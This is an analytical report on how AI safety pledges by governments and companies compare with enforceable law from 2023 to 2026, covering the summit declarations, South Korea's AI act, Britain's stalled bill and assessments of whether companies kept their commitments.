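# From AI Safety Pledges to Enforceable Rules

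## What separates a pledge from a binding rule?

AI safety pledges are public promises, by governments or by the companies that build AI systems, to limit the harm the technology may do. Since 2023, leaders have announced them at international summits, at the White House and in meetings between heads of state. Some came with a detailed text, others with little beyond a press conference. People call all of them "commitments", a word that can describe either a statement in a communiqué or a law backed by fines.

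On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed an accord on safety controls for their most advanced models. The companies promised to monitor their models, bring in an outside auditor and have a committee of directors oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A company that skipped the audit would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), so it gives courts no grounds to order the audit and agencies no grounds to fine the company.

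### Five questions

The same five questions work on any promise, whatever its title:

1. Who must act? A named company or a defined class will do. "Industry" will not.
2. What must they do? Two honest readers should be able to agree on whether it happened.
3. By when? The answer is a date, or an event that has a clear date.
4. Who checks? It has to be someone other than the party that promised. Verification is the means by which that person can check.
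5. What follows a breach? It may be a fine, a court order, the loss of a licence or, between states, a recognised legal remedy.

A binding rule specifies who must act, what they must do, by when, who checks, and what happens on a breach, and a court or authority can act on those terms. A headline pledge, meaning a public promise made before or without the detailed text needed to carry it out, often specifies only an actor and a vague action. Voluntary commitments, whose breach carries no legal penalty of its own, can be much more specific. The September accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies accepted some, including 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor, but the promises stayed voluntary, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord now specifies reasonably well who must do what and by when. Its provision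 for checking is weaker, since each company hires its own auditor, and it sets no consequence for a breach.

In *A Grammar of Institutions*, the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom similarly broke statements about conduct into parts. A norm combines an actor, a "must", "may" or "must not", an action, and the conditions under which it applies. A rule adds an "or else". By these definitions, "morally binding" describes a norm.

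### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers a better-known scheme, which grades international agreements on three scales. Obligation means the parties have a legal duty, so the general rules and procedures of law apply to their conduct. Precision means the text defines the required conduct unambiguously. Delegation means the parties have given third parties, such as courts or agencies, authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

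The three scales can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, yet delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security and cooperation, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. Abbott and colleagues rank the possible combinations by giving the most weight to obligation, then delegation, then precision, though they warn against reading the ranking strictly. They also hold that legal duties are "different in kind" from duties that rest on morality alone. On that view, the September accord is low on obligation however detailed it becomes. The December dates made it more precise but did not change its legal standing.

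The three scales partly overlap with the five questions. Precision covers what must happen and by when. Delegation covers much of who checks, but a rival state can also verify a test ban with its own seismometers, without a court or agency. The larger difference is over what happens after a breach. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left enforcement by a coercive sovereign out of their definition, because almost no international institution would meet that standard. That reason mostly doesn't apply to companies inside one country, where courts and regulators already exist, so it seems fair to ask what happens when a company ignores an AI pledge.

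More precision is not always better. US antitrust law prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade" without listing them, and it works because courts have built up precedent on what the words mean. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that precise wording can even be a sign that the parties wanted to delegate little. Vagueness becomes a problem when a text has no court or regulator to interpret it, because the actors it is meant to govern then usually interpret it themselves, as Abbott and colleagues observe of international norms.

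### What each form can compel

A summit declaration is normally a political commitment, an agreement between states that is not a treaty and creates no duty under international law. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, from the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. If a signatory ignores it, other governments can complain and apply pressure, but they have no legal claim. Abbott and colleagues caution against dismissing such texts, since non-binding declarations can over time change what states expect of one another and lead to more binding agreements.

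A company's safety commitment binds it only as long as it chooses to comply, and the same is true of a voluntary code that a government drafts for companies to sign. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Among other things, they promised to publish frontier AI frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. If a company's internal safety governance fails, no outside mechanism takes over, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates these commitments as the weakest institutional design in its sample. Under general law, a company that misleads customers or investors about its safety work may still face a claim for deception, but the claim would depend on the misleading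 statement, not on the failure to test.

An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It can get officials to act quickly, but it applies to companies only where it uses a power Congress has already granted, and a later president can revoke it. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023, applied mainly to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. His order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

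An agency rule can bind companies directly and carry penalties. The agency needs a statute that gives it the power, and in the United States it must usually publish a draft and consider public comments before issuing a rule. Courts can strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its authority. A new administration can repeal it, generally by the same slow procedure.

Statutes come closest to what Abbott and colleagues call hard law. Their example is an act of Congress that caps emissions of a pollutant. Residents have a legal duty to comply, the limit is unambiguous, and courts and agencies can interpret and enforce it. A statute can also accompany a voluntary code, as the European Union's AI Act does for the labelling of AI-generated content. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) quotes the European Commission's explanation that adherence to the code is voluntary,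 while the act's transparency requirements are legal obligations.

Technical standards, which bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write, are nearly the reverse of a headline pledge because they are highly precise but oblige nobody until a statute or a contract requires people to follow them. A pledge without any standard behind it can also fall short, at least for watermarking (placing a detectable mark in AI output), where *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* warns of "symbolic compliance", in which companies signal safety but deliver little of it.

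A treaty binds the states that accept it. After signing, a state usually must also ratify the treaty, which means confirming that it accepts the treaty as binding. The treaty must then enter into force, often after a minimum number of ratifications. A state in breach owes reparation, and the injured states may take proportionate measures in response. Treaties affect companies mainly through national law. Most arms-control agreements let a party withdraw if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. AI has one broad treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe drew up to keep AI systems consistent with human rights and democratic principles. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, describes it as legally binding but without a robust mechanism for compliance reporting and enforcement.

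### How the content changes on the way

What a text requires is separate from how much legal force it has. Abbott and colleagues point out that a non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty or statute. So when a pledge gains legal force, it may also come to require less.

Dilution is a loss of content between pledge and rule. Suppose a government has promised that every AI company will publish the results of its safety tests within 30 days. The promise could shrink in these ways:

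- Deletion: the final law requires companies to run the tests and no longer mentions publication.
- Narrower scope: the duty covers only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.
- Softer verbs: "will publish" becomes "should endeavour to publish".
- Exemption: all companies have the duty, but a clause excuses any model they build for the armed forces.
- Postponement: the duty was to start in 2027 and now starts in 2029.

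Reinterpretation changes what people think a text requires without changing its wording. In the invented case, the regulator decides that a one-page summary counts as "results". Comparing the pledge with the law line by line would not reveal this, so detecting it requires evidence of how officials and companies apply the text.

Drafters have several ways to soften a commitment. The UN climate convention requires states to limit emissions only after considering their national "priorities, objectives, and circumstances". The articles of the International Monetary Fund require members to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. In the September accord's new timetable, the companies committed to hire an auditor by the end of December, but they only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The softer verb hardly weakens the accord, because the September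 text set no date for such a meeting.

### Measuring the lag

Lag is the time from the public announcement to the first date an authority can penalise a breach. Calculating it requires up to four dates: the announcement, the detailed text, entry into legal force and first enforcement.

In an invented case, a minister promises on 1 March 2024 that companies will have to report AI accidents. The bill appears on 1 September 2024 and takes effect as law on 1 January 2025. The regulator gains the power to fine on 1 July 2026 and issues its first fine in the spring of 2027. The lag from the promise to the power to fine is 28 months. Counting only until the law took effect would give 10 months, which is too short because companies could ignore the duty without punishment for another year and a half. Counting until the first fine could mistake compliance for slow lawmaking, since perhaps nobody broke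 the rule until 2027.

Some cases need a convention for measuring the lag between a pledge and an enforceable rule. If only part of a pledge becomes enforceable, the lag applies to that part. If legislators postpone the penalties, the lag runs to the new date. For a treaty, the nearest equivalent to the date a rule becomes enforceable is entry into force, when the other parties can first use legal remedies. If no rule has followed a pledge, there is no lag yet, so only the time since the pledge can be measured.

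### One sentence, rewritten until it passes

"Companies will test their models before release" sounds clear. It could come from almost any summit.

"Companies" might mean six firms or six thousand, so the rewrite needs a class with an edge. One workable edge is the amount of computation that went into training a model, a rough stand-in for how capable it is. "Test" is worse. An engineer who typed twenty questions on a Friday afternoon would have complied. The text has to name the dangers and the method. "Before release" does set a time, but it allows a test the night before, and a trial with selected customers may or may not be a release. Nobody outside the company checks anything, and nothing happens if the company does not bother. With those holes filled, the sentence becomes:

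> A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must have it tested by an evaluator licensed by the Regulator. The evaluator must follow the Regulator's published protocol and test the model's ability to help users make biological or chemical weapons or break into computer systems. The developer must file the full results with the Regulator at least 30 days before anyone outside the company can use the model. The Regulator may inspect the developer's records and repeat any test. A developer that breaches this section is liable to a fine of up to 2 per cent of annual worldwide revenue, and the Regulator may order it to withdraw the model.

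This wording has an answer to each of the five questions, but in a press release it would only be a very precise pledge. It becomes a binding rule only if a legislature enacts it and sets up the regulator.

It also has gaps that the five questions do not catch, because they measure whether someone can enforce a promise, not whether the promise is worth enforcing. The model has to take the test, but nothing requires it to pass. The company may use the model internally for as long as it likes without testing it. The rule does not cover a dangerous model that falls just below the computation threshold. Abbott and colleagues note that precision can define loopholes as well as duties. Their example is that people who normally drive at 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a 55-mile limit.

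### The main pledges, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Pledge | Who made it | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary AI commitments | Leading US AI companies | Company commitment |
| September 2023 | Canada's code of conduct for generative AI | Canadian government, for companies to sign | Voluntary code |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | Group of Seven, for AI developers | Voluntary code |
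| October 2023 | Order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | President Biden | Executive order |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the UK summit | Summit declaration |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Sixteen companies | Company commitment |
| September 2024 | Framework Convention on AI opens for signature | Council of Europe and partner states | Treaty |
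| February 2025 | Statement of the Paris AI Action Summit | Participating governments | Summit declaration |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission, for companies to sign | Voluntary code beside a statute |
| February 2026 | Declaration of the New Delhi AI summit | Participating governments | Summit declaration |
| 2 June 2026 | Voluntary review of frontier models before release | President Trump | Executive order |
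| September 2026 | Channel for handling AI incidents | United States and China | Political commitment |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord on safety controls | President Trump and six companies | Company commitment |
| 3 December 2026 | First deadlines under the accord | The same six companies | Company commitment |

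## What did the AI summits promise, and what became law in the host countries?

None of the four summit declarations binds anyone. Two of the hosts did set out to regulate AI at home. South Korea, which co-hosted the second summit, now has an AI law with fines in it. Britain, which started the series, promised a law in 2024 and has yet to introduce a bill. (France legislates on AI mainly through the European Union, and the New Delhi declaration gave India nothing to enact.)

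### Bletchley

Britain convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), twenty-eight countries and the European Union accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Both the United States and China agreed to this statement, which was a real diplomatic result.

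The countries' commitments to address the harm were much more modest. They declared that they "resolve to work together" and would "intensify and sustain our cooperation". They would build safety policies at home, "recognising our approaches may differ". On companies, they went no further than to "encourage all relevant actors" to be transparent about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. It is hard to see how a government could breach any of these commitments without refusing to attend further meetings.

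A smaller group went a little further on the second day, when leaders of ten of the countries and the EU, without China, met executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to discuss testing new models. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays for the think tank Carnegie India, describes the result as an agreement on state-led testing before deployment. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), starts more cautiously, where the leaders "recognised the importance of bringing together" governments and developers. It was left to national law whether a government could require a test if a company declined, and the British government still cannot.

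### Seoul

The second summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, but China did not. Safety was now one of three "interrelated goals", alongside innovation and inclusivity. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the leaders "support" efforts to create safety institutes, "strive to promote cooperation" on research, and "note" the promises that companies had made the same day.

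Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer, more substantive statement on the second day. They recognised their "role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions, which is the nearest any summit text comes to a promise of national rules. They also addressed thresholds, the points at which a model's risks become severe unless someone reduces them. The UK government's press notice, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), described countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own wording was more tentative. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit in France. The statement issued in Paris nine months later contained no thresholds.

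The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised more than the governments did. Nine of them are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu signed although the Chinese government put its name to none of the summit's texts. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered commitments. The ones that matter most work as a sequence:

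1. The company assesses the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and gives specific examples.
3. It explains how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing how the model behaves or by securing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone who steals them can run).
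4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Each company was to publish all this in a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", so by 10 February 2025.

The commitments do rather well on the first three of the five questions. They name the companies, describe a document and give a deadline. Anyone can check whether a framework is online. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered twelve companies with published policies in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

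The promise to stop is much weaker. Each company chooses its own threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether its safeguards keep the risk below that threshold. The text also allows a company's approach to "evolve in the future" as long as it publishes its reasons. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could help an untrained person make a pathogen, builds such a model, and then moves the threshold to expert-level help. If it publishes an explanation, it has arguably kept its promise. However, the signatories accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and a company that loosened its threshold a week before a launch would have to do so publicly. This provides some restraint, but only if outsiders notice and care.

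Outsiders have little to go on beyond what the companies publish. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercially sensitive details to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help check them, so a company can comply by writing that outsiders have no role. There is also no penalty for a breach. Several people who welcomed the commitments knew about these limits. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summits' scientific report, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that the commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Some American states later wrote parts of them into law.

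### Paris and New Delhi

The names of the meetings changed with the subject. Bletchley was the AI Safety Summit, Paris the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Singh and colleagues counted how often each declaration refers to safety:

| Summit | References to safety | Endorsed by | US | UK | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 15 | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
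| Seoul, May 2024 | 14 | 10 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 90 countries, EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The contents of the statements shifted in the same direction as the word counts, which are a crude measure because a text can use "safety" fifteen times without requiring any safety measures. The Paris statement concentrated on sustainability, human rights and access. "Safe" was one of seven adjectives in its aim, quoted by Reuters, of "ensuring AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

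The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit statement for different reasons. Vice President Vance told the summit that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation and that the discussion should turn to AI's opportunities. Singh and colleagues report that the British government found the statement unclear on global governance and too weak on national security.

The British explanation looks odd given that both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, which mentions neither national security nor global governance (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Its seven themes include energy efficiency, reskilling and access to computing power. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The endorsers "recognize" and "take note of" a series of charters, playbooks and platforms, several of which the text also labels "non-binding". A working group on safe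 and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of testing tools. The declaration instead includes a "Trusted AI Commons", which appears to be the same project renamed.

Singh and colleagues see the broad endorsement as a success for India in balancing divergent approaches. The declaration had the most signatories of the series, and for many of the governments there, access to AI was a more pressing problem than losing control of a frontier model. But one would also expect many governments to sign a declaration that imposes no obligations on them.

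The companies also promised less. Thirteen developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, agreed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. Both commitments are useful, but neither concerns thresholds or stopping. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that risks from child safety to loss of control were much discussed in the corridors but "didn't make it to the official outcome" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Nobody withdrew the Seoul commitments, so they remained in place, but the summit that might have checked on them dealt with other matters.

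### What the summits built

The summits' clearest products are institutions. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own the same week. Others followed, and in Seoul the leaders declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" of such institutes.

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singh and colleagues say the institutes now test mainly for national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whereas earlier they were also concerned with bias. They call this a broadening, but the institutes seem at least as much to have replaced one concern with another, since the British government said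 at the renaming that its institute would not focus on bias. The remaining focus is fairly close to the risks the Bletchley Declaration singled out, which were cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control.

The other lasting product is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence by a large panel of experts led by Bengio. The Seoul ministers expected the full version before the Paris summit, and it came out on time in January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026. Governments kept this promise because they only had to fund the report and let the scientists write it, without having to act on the findings.

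### The Hiroshima code gets a questionnaire

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the Group of Seven (G7) large democracies published a separate, voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, drawn up in their Hiroshima Process. It lists eleven actions, including identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life and publicly reporting its capabilities and limits. Until reporting on compliance was added later, there was no way to show who followed the code.

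The G7 then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets many policy standards, to design a reporting system for the code. The OECD opened a standard questionnaire in February 2025 and published the first answers in April, about eighteen months after the code. The questions are open-ended. One is about how the organisation defines and classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Amazon's reply mainly covers its Nova models and cites the company's own frontier framework, which Amazon wrote under a different voluntary code and which sets "Critical Capability Thresholds" for the main categories of risk.

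Even so, the questionnaire improves on a bare pledge. Readers can compare companies' answers to the same question, and a false answer would be a public statement that might interest a consumer or securities regulator. But the OECD doesn't audit the answers, companies choose whether to file, and there is no penalty for ignoring the code. Three years after its publication, the code still hasn't become law, so there is no lag between pledge and law to measure.

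### Britain's missing bill

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 general election, published on 13 June, promised "binding regulation" on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, and in the King's Speech of 17 July, which set out its legislative plans, the new government made a weaker commitment to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The list of bills for the session did not include an AI bill, and the government had still not introduced one by December 2026.

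On 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator with strong sanctions. According to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones. Developers work with the AI Security Institute voluntarily, and the institute has no statutory power. Ministers had two months to respond to the committee's twenty recommendations (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026).

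The House of Commons business committee followed on 18 November with *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which is more specific about frontier models. It lists ten gaps in British law, including statutory access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment. The last would be the legal counterpart to the promise not to deploy that companies made at the Seoul summit. Two and a half years after co-hosting that summit, Britain has no way to enforce the promise.

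Andy Burnham, now prime minister, is seeking a global agreement on AI. He said in September that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to broker one, as reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he named it the "Manchester Compact" and gave it four guardrails, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Under these guardrails, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and "quick to report incidents". Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The announcement did not include an AI bill.

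A British law might have trouble reaching the decisions that matter because, as the business committee notes, most of the leading models come from firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. This supports the international route, but less than it seems to, because a country can set conditions for selling a model on its own market wherever the developer is based, as the EU does. The committee still asked for domestic legislation alongside an international convention, on the ground that no single approach would be enough.

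The Compact is a pledge at about the stage Bletchley reached in 2023, with better subject matter. The second and third guardrails address two of the committee's ten gaps in outline. The four guardrails leave open who could order a company to stop, how quickly "quick" is, and what form the agreement would take. The government is more specific about cyberattacks in the same announcement. Under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, providers of essential services would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face fines. There is no such deadline or fine for AI incidents. The AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and those may supply some of the missing detail. The wait is a concern because the institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's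 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### South Korea's act

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Lawmakers had been working on AI bills for several years, so the summit was at most a partial cause. Still, South Korea is the only summit host to have turned the general subject of the declarations into binding rules.

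The act covers foreign companies whose AI affects users in South Korea, and large ones without an office there must appoint a local representative. Companies must label generated content and tell users when a product runs on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Operators of high-impact systems must manage risks, keep records and provide human oversight. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, a threshold set by government decree, must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. AI used only for national defence or security is exempt.

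The duty on large models closely resembles the first part of the Seoul commitments, but the act doesn't require developers to set thresholds for intolerable risk or to abandon a model that crosses one. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation of the act, but a developer that properly assessed a dangerous model, filed its report and released the model anyway may not have violated it.

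The penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Companies can be fined for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an order from the ministry. A developer that skips its risk assessment can therefore be fined only if the ministry finds the breach and orders a correction, and the developer ignores the order.

The ministry also said it would not fine companies for at least a year after the act took effect, to give them time to adjust. The legal power to fine came 20 months after the ministers' statement of 22 May 2024, in which South Korea recognised its role in setting up such frameworks. With the grace period, the first fine would come at least 32 months after the statement, in late January 2027 or later, unless the ministry changes its mind.

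## Have AI companies done what they promised?

AI companies have mostly kept the promises that are easy to keep and visible to outsiders, such as describing what a new model can do. Their record is worse, or at least harder to establish, on securing their models and withholding models that look dangerous. Researchers have checked in some detail the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024.

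### Eight promises to the White House

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first set of voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, grades all sixteen on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using evidence public by the end of 2024. The table shows the companies' average score on each of the eight commitments.

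| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test models for dangers, internally and with outside experts ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from thieves and insiders | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
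| Publish models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | 7 | 64% |
| Research the risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Support work on society's greatest challenges, and public education about AI | 3 | 35% |

The commitments have no deadlines, and the White House set up no way to monitor them. The companies intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force" (Digital Watch, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*). President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not cancel them.

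In the July text, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, says they would therefore apply only to the next generation of models. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this left out any system no more capable than GPT-4, then the best on the market. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the test, applying the commitments to models more powerful than the best one the signing company had produced.

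The July wording covers a new model only if it is stronger than every current model, while the September wording covers any model stronger than the company's own best. The pledge therefore became broader between July and September. If a company's best model is well behind GPT-4 and it releases a stronger one that still trails GPT-4, only the September wording covers the release. The two tests are equivalent for the company in the lead, and neither covers a cheaper, weaker model that a company releases after its flagship. It is also unclear what "current" means in the July text. If it means the summer of 2023, the text covers most large models released since, but if it means the day of release, the text covers only models that beat every rival.

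### Turning a vague promise into a score

The commitments are too vague to grade directly. In the seventh, for example, the companies promise to give their trust and safety teams more power, advance AI safety research, advance privacy, protect children and manage AI's risks proactively. Wang and colleagues turned the first four of these promises into indicators, such as whether a company protects children. They wrote no indicator for managing risks proactively, perhaps because almost any activity would satisfy it.

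The researchers then set a standard for each indicator. To pass the first, a company had to publicly identify a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Anthropic had made safety a company-wide goal, but the researchers found no evidence that it had empowered such a team, so it scored zero. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps without deducting points for contradictory ones. Meta therefore passed the indicator on protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

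Other graders could have reached different totals from the same documents. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of 480 judgments (76%). The whole team discussed and settled the rest.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the July group scored higher because the commitments fitted its existing business better.

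Some of the high scores mean little. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks for watermarking, while the eight that do averaged 84%. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

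Securing model weights had the lowest average score of the eight areas, whichever of the paper's figures is used. The abstract and introduction report an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero. The detailed tables give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, which does not prove a breach. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything, and a company might guard its weights well and have good security reasons not to disclose how. The researchers accept this but argue that it is fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the companies made the commitments publicly and say they favour transparency. They add that at least one company met each weight-security indicator, which suggests that others could disclose more without helping thieves.

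That is a good argument for asking companies to publish more, but a score of zero doesn't show that a company broke its promise. The 53% is better read as the share of promises for which the public has evidence. It also doesn't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, since some of the companies would have done these things anyway.

### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The Seoul promise to publish a frontier AI framework is easier to check. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, before the summit, and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. All the signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish theirs. By November of that year, at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework, more than half of them during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

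Nine months after the deadline, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories, but 40% of the twenty had not kept the simplest promise in the text. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight without a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI. The other five appear to be IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, since SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has graded the frameworks of twelve companies and none of these five is among them.

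The frameworks that exist vary a lot in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, scored each one against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are strict for a field only a few years old, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so technical limits alone don't explain the low scores.

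The grades cover only written commitments, and a company could behave better or worse than its document. Still, several findings bear on what the companies promised in Seoul, where they agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold had been breached. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, usually because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most used phrases such as "may consider" when describing a pause in development. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

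### Companies that rewrote their own rules

Companies can also change a framework after publishing it, and several have. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. In the version that replaced it that August, xAI wrote only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "may notify". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

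They say the same of Google DeepMind's move from version 2.0 of its framework to version 3.0. One old threshold was a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates". Google also replaced the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function" and added a provision for considering how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

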